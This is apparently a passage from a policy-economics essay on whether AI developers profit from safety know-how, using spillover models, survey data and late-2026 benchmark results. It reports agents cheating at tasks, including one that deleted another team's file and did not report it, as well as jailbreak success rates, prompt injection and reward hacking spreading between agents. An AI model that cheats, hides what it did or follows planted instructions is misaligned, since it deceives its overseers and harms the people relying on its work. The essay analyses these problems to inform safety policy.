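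Secrecy had become more important by 1994, when Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). Secrecy and being first to market each protected just over half of new products, while patents came last. In 24 of the 33 industries that could be matched with the earlier survey, secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products, compared with none before. The researchers didn't know what had caused the change.

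Both surveys record managers' opinions about manufacturing, so the exact scores don't carry over to AI. But a patent would presumably be even less useful for protecting a collection of jailbreaks, since the applicant would have to publish them.

Know-how that is hard to copy can usually still be copied. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, a legal copy cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. In many of those cases, the innovator's long experience with related products had given it know-how that its patents didn't reveal. Some of the figures are estimates, because 14 of the products had no imitator yet.

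Companies introduced these products anyway, apparently mainly because they expected to profit even if copies appeared within a few years. In a separate sample of 17 innovations, Mansfield's team found a median rate of return of 25% for the company and 56% for society. Safety know-how could therefore be worth paying for even if rivals eventually get much of the benefit.

A lead also has to last long enough to matter. Levin and colleagues asked how long a rival would need to copy a typical unpatented process and make a real difference to the market. In 74 of 129 lines of business, the median answer was a year or less. A year is a long time in AI, and a developer that blocked fewer honest users for that long could win a lot of business. But it would have to retune its probes and thresholds for each new model to keep the lead. Copying may also be cheaper in AI than in Mansfield's figures, which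 include factories and equipment, because a rival that already runs a frontier model can add a safeguard without building either.

### What customers can see

Companies in most industries have some reason to make their products safe, because customers avoid dangerous ones. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this requires both the company and its customers to know how safe the product is. Customers can find out before they buy or from the harm the product does afterwards, and they have to refuse unsafe products or pay less for them. The researchers, who then worked at OpenAI, doubted that customers of advanced AI would know enough, and compared them to airline passengers, who can't judge the safety of a plane's software for themselves.

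Customers have particular trouble judging rare failures. Suppose one model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, and a rival's model does so in one out of 200,000. If the two failure rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of conversations a customer would have to check with each model is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The customer would need about 4.7 million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company whose staff held 20,000 conversations a day with each model would need 235 working days, and somebody would have to check every conversation for harm. Both developers would probably have replaced their models by then.

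Unnecessary refusals are much easier to compare. If one model wrongly refuses 2% of requests and the other 1%, the same formula gives about 2,400 conversations, which that company's staff would have in about an hour. Customers therefore learn quickly which model wrongly refuses more often, but they may never learn which is more dangerous.

Developers have a commercial reason to get better at blocking attackers without blocking honest users, because rivals can't quickly copy that skill and customers notice the result. When Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026, for example, any biologist using the model could have seen the difference. But customers see only the refusals, so they will reward a developer for setting a poor classifier to let more through as well as for building a better one.

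A rare failure that makes the news may not help safer developers. A competitor can win a client by fixing software that another company's model couldn't fix. But if that model tries to blackmail the client, the competitor can hardly prove that its own model never would. The client may decide to use less AI from all developers, so careful developers would lose business too.

This argument is weaker for failures that happen often. A company whose AI agent deletes files every week can try another agent and see whether the deletions stop. Outside testers could also help with rarer failures if they know what to test for, because they can run far more tests than any one customer and publish a comparison.

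### What customers pay for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Anthropic makes a similar case in an information sheet for business customers, promising fewer public-relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines. In the sheet, a product manager at GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, says Claude stood out in GitLab's tests for limiting "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors", and also praises its consistent and accurate code.

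These are sales pitches, and Anthropic chose which customer to quote, but they are useful evidence of what the company thinks will sell. Everything promised in the sheet protects the customer, and much of it is hard to separate from ordinary reliability. GitLab's manager, for example, mentions unsafe behaviour together with distracting behaviour.

Demand for safety probably varies between markets. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with companies, investors and officials. It predicts that governments and businesses will be more averse to risk than consumers, who may know little about a model's safety and may not bear the harm it causes. It also notes that a developer using its own model internally has no outside customer. The paper doesn't measure how much extra any of these groups would pay for safety.

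Business buyers don't seem to look at safety first. In a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, reported in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, the leading measures of success for AI were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Buyers may still consider safety, for example by ruling out unsafe models before comparing the rest. But a buyer who only requires a minimum safety standard gives a developer no reason to go far beyond it.

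Anthropic's recent sales support the same conclusion. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, attributes the slowdown largely to the practical quality of Anthropic's models compared with rivals'. The reasons it gives include unpopular Opus models, problems with data retention on Fable, and how impressive OpenAI's Astra was, but not that customers thought a competitor was safer.

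In its filing, Anthropic seems to treat capability as the main way to beat rivals. According to Mowshowitz, the company tells investors that it will lose to them unless it can use AI to build better AI. He also thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would give up for safety, which would be strange if investors saw safety as a reliable source of profit. This is one person's reading of one company's filing, and companies have to emphasize risks in such filings.

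Customers probably pay for safety that protects them. A bank has a strong reason to choose a model that won't leak its clients' details, but very little reason to pay extra for that model's refusal to help a stranger make a nerve agent.

### Two developers competing on safety

A small model shows how much depends on customers. Two developers, $i$ and $j$, each decide how much to invest in safety. Developer $i$'s investment is $x_i$, and a share $\beta$ of what each developer learns leaks to the other. The safety of developer $i$'s model is then

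$$s_i = x_i + \beta x_j$$

If $\beta$ is 0, nothing leaks, and if it is 1, the rival gets everything. Developer $i$'s payoff is

$$U_i = a(s_i-s_j) + b\,s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}x_i^2$$

The first term is the business a developer wins by being safer than its rival, so $a$ measures how strongly customers respond to a difference in safety. The second is the losses it avoids, such as lawsuits and repairs, regardless of what its rival does. The last is the cost of the investment, which rises faster and faster because the developer makes the easy improvements first.

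One more unit of investment raises the developer's own safety by 1 and its rival's by $\beta$. It therefore brings in $a(1-\beta)$ from customers and saves $b$ in losses, while the extra cost is $x_i$. The developer keeps investing until the gain equals the cost:

$$x = a(1-\beta) + b$$

Leakage always reduces investment in this model, but it also spreads the results. Levin and colleagues describe the same tension between what the economist Michael Spence called the incentive effect and the efficiency effect of spillovers. The safety of each developer's AI model is $(1+\beta)x$, and the table shows how the two effects balance when $b$ is 1.

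| Share that leaks | Investment, strong demand ($a=4$) | Safety, strong demand | Investment, weak demand ($a=0.5$) | Safety, weak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.125 | 4.5 | 5.06 | 1.44 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If customers respond strongly to safety, keeping know-how private works well. Full sharing cuts investment from 5 to 1 and safety from 5 to 2. A little leakage does no harm, though. Safety peaks when

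$$\beta = \frac{b}{2a}$$

which is 0.125 here, and it doesn't drop below its level under complete secrecy until more than a quarter of the know-how leaks. A developer could lose some staff and publish a few papers without making anyone less safe.

Full sharing is best if customers hardly respond, specifically whenever $a$ is no more than half of $b$. Developers then invest mainly to avoid their own losses, and secrecy does little except stop each of them from using what the other has learned.

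The numbers are invented, but the comparison suggests treating different kinds of know-how differently. Customers notice unnecessary refusals, so a developer that had to give away its tuning methods for reducing them might invest much less in those methods. Customers rarely notice how well a model resists requests for help with weapons, so sharing know-how about that should do less damage to incentives. It is also the kind of know-how that the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to exchange.

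The model also gives antitrust officials a reason to be careful about agreements to share safety know-how. With strong demand and no leakage, each developer invests 5 to win customers from the other, but neither wins any. Each avoids losses worth 5 but pays 12.5 for the investment. If they agreed to share everything, each would invest only 1 and end up 9 units better off, while safety would fall by more than half. Two companies could call such an agreement safety cooperation even though most of their profit from it came from no longer competing on safety.

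### Harm that neither developer pays for

Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company's shareholders and customers would bear only a small part of the harm from such a catastrophe. The rest is a safety externality, which neither $a$ nor $b$ includes.

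Suppose each unit of safety in either model also spares outsiders harm worth $h=20$. If nothing leaks, the best investment for society as a whole is

$$x^{*} = b + h = 21$$

The customer term $a$ cancels out because every customer one developer gains is lost by the other. Even with strong demand and perfect secrecy, each developer invests 5, less than a quarter of the socially optimal amount.

Secrecy also limits the benefit of each investment. If everything leaked, each unit of investment would make both models safer, so the best investment would rise to 42 and the safety of each model would rise from 21 to 84. No developer would choose to invest 42 on its own. A government that wanted this result would have to arrange the sharing and either fund the research or require it.

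CNAS recommends transparency, clearer legal liability, insurance and government purchasing to raise the demand for safety. In the model, transparency would raise $a$ by helping customers compare developers. A government that bought only from developers with strong safeguards would also raise $a$. Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm they cause to outsiders, which would move that harm from $h$ to $b$. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging careless developers more.

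If a developer had to pay for all the harm to outsiders and nothing leaked, it would invest 25. This is slightly too much, because it would still invest partly to take customers from its rival. A more serious problem is that a developer can't pay more in damages than it owns. Liability should therefore work reasonably well for a leaked medical record but poorly for a pandemic, where the harm to outsiders is greatest.

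Developers may also care about strangers for their own sake. Askell and colleagues stress that the people who run and work for AI companies want more than profit, and that treating companies as purely profit-driven could help make them so. In the model, investment would reach 21 only if this concern were worth 16 units to the developer for each unit of safety, four times as much as strong customer demand. Some founders may care that much, but their competitors and shareholders may not.

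### When leakage raises investment

The model so far ignores absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal used in 1989 to argue that leakage can raise investment. A change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer that invests $x_i$ can use only a fraction $x_i/10$ of what leaks:

$$s_i = x_i + \beta\,\frac{x_i}{10}\,x_j$$

A developer that does no research now learns nothing from its rival, and one that invests 5 can use half of what leaks. Each developer's best choice, when the other does the same, becomes

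$$x = \frac{a+b}{1-b\beta/10}$$

With strong demand, full leakage now raises investment from 5 to about 5.6 and safety from 5 to about 8.6. Leakage gives the developer an extra reason to invest, because doing its own research lets it use more of its rival's. The developer also loses less from its own leaks, because the rival can use only part of them.

The early semiconductor industry may be an example of leakage helping research. Levin and colleagues write that the technology advanced quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, as each improvement built on earlier ones, and suggest strong protection might have made this impossible. They also found that research managers rated independent research as the best way to learn about a rival's technology, ahead of hiring its staff or reading its publications. One manager said finding out what a competitor had done could also help with unrelated projects.

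This effect may weaken as AI agents get better at adapting published methods. Suppose agents let any developer use half of what leaks without doing its own research, while the other half still takes research. Full leakage then cuts investment from 5 to about 3.2. But safety stays at about 5.2, slightly above its level under secrecy, because both developers can use more of what they learn.

Leakage could also raise investment if a rival's accidents frighten away everyone's customers. Let $c$ be what a developer gains from each unit of its rival's safety, because fewer accidents anywhere mean more trust in AI. In the original model, investment becomes

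$$x = a + b + \beta(c-a)$$

If $c$ is larger than $a$, leakage increases investment. With $a=0.5$, $b=1$ and $c=2$, full sharing raises investment from 1.5 to 3 and safety from 1.5 to 6. A developer in this position would gain by giving its know-how away, as American nuclear utilities gained by helping each other after Three Mile Island. AI companies may not be in this position yet. They compete for the same customers, which makes $a$ larger, and nobody has measured how much business one developer loses when another has an accident.

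### What recent models of AI competition assume

Two economic models from autumn 2026 describe competition between frontier developers in much more detail, but developers cannot sell safety in either one. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Each firm's profit rises with its own capabilities and falls with its rival's. If the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

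The threshold represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, and it rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Safety knowledge is therefore freely available to both firms, and neither pays to produce it or can use it to win customers.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms may restrain themselves without government help if the risk of disaster is high enough. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain. But at moderate risk, both firms may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as they can develop AI. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because one can build a lead before the other responds.

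Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes nearly the opposite assumption about safety knowledge. Each of three developers builds up its own, and none leaks to the others while they work separately. But every developer devotes the same fixed 5% of its computing power to safety, and customers don't reward a developer for doing more. Developers win customers by arriving first, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

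In terms of the two-developer model, Gan sets leakage at zero, and Fudenberg and Koh treat safety knowledge as common property. Both papers leave out customers' demand for safety. Their results therefore can't show whether hard-to-copy know-how would make safety profitable, but they do show what a developer might do with better safety know-how.

In Gan's main scenario, racing developers have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure taken from another group's scenario and not estimated from data. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and developers don't change speed, the chance falls to 63%. But developers respond by raising the share of their computing power used to make models more capable from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan tests where safety research becomes more productive, this faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

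Devoting more computing power to safety runs into the same problem. If every developer raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%, because developers would also race harder. With a common limit on the pace of research as well, it would fall to about 4%. Developers race partly because each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds, and partly because moving faster wins customers from the others.

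Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings at once. None could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance everyone's models and add to a danger they all shared. In the model, developers would then slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together. In practice, publication comes with delays, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. Even so, the result is a reason to treat capability research and safety methods differently, because keeping capability research private gives a developer a reason to hurry, while keeping safety methods private may give it a reason to improve them.

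## Whether it leaves some developers much less safe

Hard-to-copy know-how may give its owner a reason to invest, but people who use other developers' models don't benefit from it. Tests published in late 2026 show wide gaps in safety between models. They don't show what caused the gaps, and one of the widest is between two models from the same company.

### How far apart the models are

The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the benchmark puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

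The table gives the share of runs in which each model cheated. Open-weight models are ones whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
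| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheats every time in only one scenario scores 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is less than 4 percentage points and could come from a single scenario. But Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in at least 16, which is far too many to explain by bad luck.

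The gaps are narrower for weapons. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at least once about 51% of the time with Astra and 95% of the time with Neon. A developer could do much better than this by quickly banning suspicious accounts, which the single-attempt rate doesn't measure.

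The ranking of developers also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking them. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and sells private ones to AI developers. Its weapons figures don't show how many honest chemists each model refuses to help, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that counts both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, though four of its five tests are public and developers may have trained on them.

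Other testers have found much higher or much lower rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the prompt didn't forbid it. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs it checked from a similar benchmark. The two studies counted different things, and NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected, not how any model behaves in general. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from the company that now tops Gray Swan's table. UK AISI used an automated monitor that misses some cases, so it treats its rates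 as minimums.

A claim that one model is safer than another means only that the first scored better on tests somebody built, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out. The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% may disappear on a different test, but a difference as large as 4% versus 50% would probably remain.

Government testers have also compared open-weight models with closed ones. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. These results are more than a year old and cover one Chinese developer. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American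 industry, but the gap is too large for favourable presentation to explain.

### What companies promise

Ratings of whole companies cover governance as well as models. For the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first and led in five of six areas, though the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". Ranking first doesn't mean a company is safe, since AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole did badly on existential threats.

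Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed rating in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI (now SpaceXAI) 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

These scores measure what companies promise, so a company with good habits and a vague document does badly, while one that breaks its promises can do well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, despite a commitment to share them. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. Alibaba has published no framework, though it gives away some of the best safeguard classifiers.

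### Why some developers lag

A developer may sell a less safe model because it doesn't know how to do better, can't afford to, hasn't tried very hard or has decided not to. Only the first reason is a lack of know-how.

Google's results show most clearly that a developer's know-how doesn't reach every model it sells, even within one company. Google understood reward hacking well enough to publish a careful account of how a misplaced penalty had encouraged it, yet it also sells the model that cheats most in Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash. This may be partly because the model belongs to an older generation and Google may have learned to reduce cheating only afterwards. Flash models are also built to be fast and cheap. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, though both came out in November 2026. Such differences within one company are less surprising given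 Szulanski's survey of companies that struggled to copy good practice between their own departments.

Cheating rates varied a lot between versions of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, a bigger gap than the one between Fable 5.2 and Neon. A customer who picks a developer by reputation and then uses its older or cheaper model may get a much less safe model than they expected.

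The frameworks allow a clearer test of whether secrecy is to blame, because every good practice in them is already public. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best published practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Most of the companies scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk, although a company can appoint one without knowing a rival's secrets.

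Some companies have dropped safeguards they had already designed, and so clearly knew about. A draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version left them out. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that other leading companies have also quietly retreated from some of their safety protocols.

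Even the leading developers run some tests without safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that it chose to run the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in without its safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic said much the same about tests in which Claude models hacked three companies. Developers do this because they can't measure what a model is capable of if a classifier keeps stopping it. But the companies with the best scores on cheating also had some of the year's worst accidents, and better classifiers would not have prevented accidents in tests that didn't use them.

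Money can't explain much of the difference in safety between the largest developers, because Google and SpaceXAI can both afford large safety teams. It may explain more about small developers, which have to pay for biosecurity advice and red-teamers out of much lower revenue. Some useful steps cost almost nothing, though. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and listed what was forbidden, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after being told not to, so a developer would have to test the instruction on its own model, which would take a few days.

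Some developers also choose to release their models' weights. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and can often train away its refusals. Learning from rivals how to tune classifiers would not prevent this.

Missing know-how is a more plausible cause of the smaller safety gaps between companies that are all working on safeguards. OpenAI and Google both spend heavily on weapons safeguards and share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, but Google's newest model is still easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's. OpenAI's private attack records or better-tuned thresholds could explain the difference, but so could a decision by Google to block fewer scientists. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

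The causes also overlap. A newcomer that sets its classifier loosely to keep its customers has made a choice, but its poor know-how meant that a stricter setting would drive more of them away. Still, most of the widest gaps are in areas that published methods or simple decisions could improve, so hard-to-copy know-how probably explains less of them than effort and choice do. Finding out how much less would require lending a lagging developer the leader's data, tools and engineers for a few months and testing its models before and after.

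### The lowest wall and the best shot

How much the gaps matter depends on the risk. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. He imagined an island where each citizen owns a slice of land and builds the sea wall along its coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the island is only as safe as its least careful citizen makes it. He contrasted this with a city whose missile batteries all fire at one incoming missile. A single hit saves everyone, so only the best shot counts. In the ordinary case, contributions simply add up. If $x_i$ is what person $i$ contributes, the amount of protection $X$ is

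$$X=\min_i x_i,\qquad X=\max_i x_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad X=\sum_i x_i$$

for the weakest link, the best shot and the sum.

Help with weapons is close to a weakest-link risk. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok or download an open model, and needs only one model that is both capable enough and badly guarded. Weak safeguards on a weak model do little harm, which gives the leading developers some time. But each year more developers have models capable enough to be worth attacking, so attackers have more chances to find one that is badly guarded.

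When AI agents work together, how much they cheat may also depend on the worst of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling the cheat as rejected didn't stop most agents from copying it. If this also happens between agents from different developers, a careless developer's model could lead a careful developer's model to cheat, which would be a serious problem for businesses that use both.

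Research is more like the missile battery. If one developer finds a reliable way to stop models from hiding their cheating, other developers don't have to find it again. But the discovery protects their users only if it reaches those developers, so know-how that is hard to copy does the most harm in the best-shot case. One exception is when a developer uses its model to find and fix flaws in widely used software, because the fix protects everyone who installs it, whichever AI they use.

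Everyday harms such as deleted files and leaked data add up across users, so how much a developer's models are used matters as much as how often they fail. A model that cheated in 0.8% of 100 million tasks would cheat 800,000 times, while one that cheated in 50% of 1 million tasks would cheat 500,000 times. Improving a popular model that is already fairly safe can therefore prevent more harm than fixing a much less safe one that few people use.

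Major accidents also add up, roughly, but the worst developer can dominate the total. Suppose three developers have independent yearly risks of causing one of 1%, 2% and 10%. The chance of at least one accident is

$$1-(0.99\times 0.98\times 0.90)\approx 12.7\%$$

| Change | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| None | 12.7% |
| Halve the safest developer's risk | 12.2% |
| Remove the safest developer's risk completely | 11.8% |
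| Halve the worst developer's risk | 7.8% |
| Bring the worst developer down to 2% | 4.9% |

Halving the worst developer's risk cuts total risk by more than a third, while halving the safest developer's risk hardly changes it. The safest developer would reduce total risk about nine times as much by teaching the worst one to match the second-safest as by perfecting its own safeguards. But teaching would also help a competitor, so the safest developer probably won't do it unprompted.

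Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a public good less when the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. In his example, an island is only as safe from flooding as its lowest seawall, so nobody can rely on a neighbour to make up for their own low wall. This result doesn't fit AI companies very well. A flood harms every islander, including the one with the lowest wall, whereas the developer of an unsafe model may bear little of the harm it causes. If so, the developer has little reason to make the model safer.

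### A rival that spends nothing

The two-developer model of competition on safety assumed that both developers invest. Suppose instead that one of them spends nothing, perhaps because its customers don't ask about safety and it expects never to pay for an accident. Its model is then only as safe as the share $\beta$ of the other's know-how that leaks to it. The investing developer still chooses $x=a(1-\beta)+b$, so the rival's safety is

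$$s_{\text{rival}}=\beta x=\beta\,(a+b-a\beta)$$

which is highest when

$$\beta=\frac{a+b}{2a}$$

With strong customer demand ($a=4$, $b=1$), the peak is at 0.625.

| Share that leaks | Investor's safety | Rival's safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.125 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 5.06 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.56 | 4.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The best amount of leakage depends on which of Hirshleifer's cases applies. If overall safety depends only on the safest model, complete secrecy is best. If it is the sum of every model's safety, an eighth of the know-how should leak. If it depends only on the least safe model, five eighths should leak, even though this halves the investor's own safety. A policy that makes sense for preventing everyday mistakes can therefore be quite wrong for preventing models from helping with weapons.

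Leakage is a poor way to make the rival safer, since it never raises the rival's safety above 1.56. A law requiring the rival to invest 2 of its own money in safety would make it safer than that even with no leakage, and the other developer would stay at 5. But the law would work only if a regulator could tell whether the money bought any safety.

The table also makes the generous assumption that a rival doing no safety work can use whatever leaks. If the rival needs its own research to absorb outside knowledge, as Cohen and Levinthal argued, its safety stays at zero however much its competitor publishes. Better papers won't help a developer that has nobody to read them, but it might benefit from a free classifier that a single engineer can install, or from a cloud provider that switches one on by default.

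### When a gap does some good

A developer that is well ahead on safety can show regulators what to ask for, and its competitors will find it hard to call a safeguard impossible when it already uses one. One company piloted the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and California and the European Union had written such policies into their rules.

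But Stelling and colleagues gave a median score of 18%, which suggests that many followers copied the document's headings and left out most of the commitments. Leaders can also lower other companies' standards. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so if one company loosens its safeguards, others may feel free to do the same.

A developer that leads in safety may also lose less by slowing down. If it can test and fix a new model in one month while its rivals need four, it can delay a release until the model is ready and still be first. Customers who trust it may wait. This holds only if the safest developer is also among the most capable, and if it uses its advantage to be more cautious. In Gan's model of the race between developers, they responded to better safety research by going faster, which cancelled part of the gain in safety.

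The argument from diversity is stronger than it looks, though it doesn't apply to every risk. If every developer copies the same safeguard, a single flaw exposes all of them. Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance per year that an attacker fully bypasses their safeguards. With three unrelated designs, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is about 5.9%, and the chance that all three fail is about one in 125,000. With one shared design, both chances are 2%.

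The shared design is therefore safer against an attacker who needs to break only one model, as long as it is no worse than the others, because three different designs would give that attacker three chances to find a weakness. Different designs help when one model can cover for another, for example when a bank uses one company's model to check the work of another company's model, or when a hospital needs at least one system it can still trust after an attack.

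Developers could exchange attacks and test results instead of finished safeguards, which would give them much of the benefit of sharing while keeping their designs different. Each developer would learn where its safeguards were weak and could fix them in its own way. The exchange would not make a developer safer if it had decided not to fix those weaknesses.
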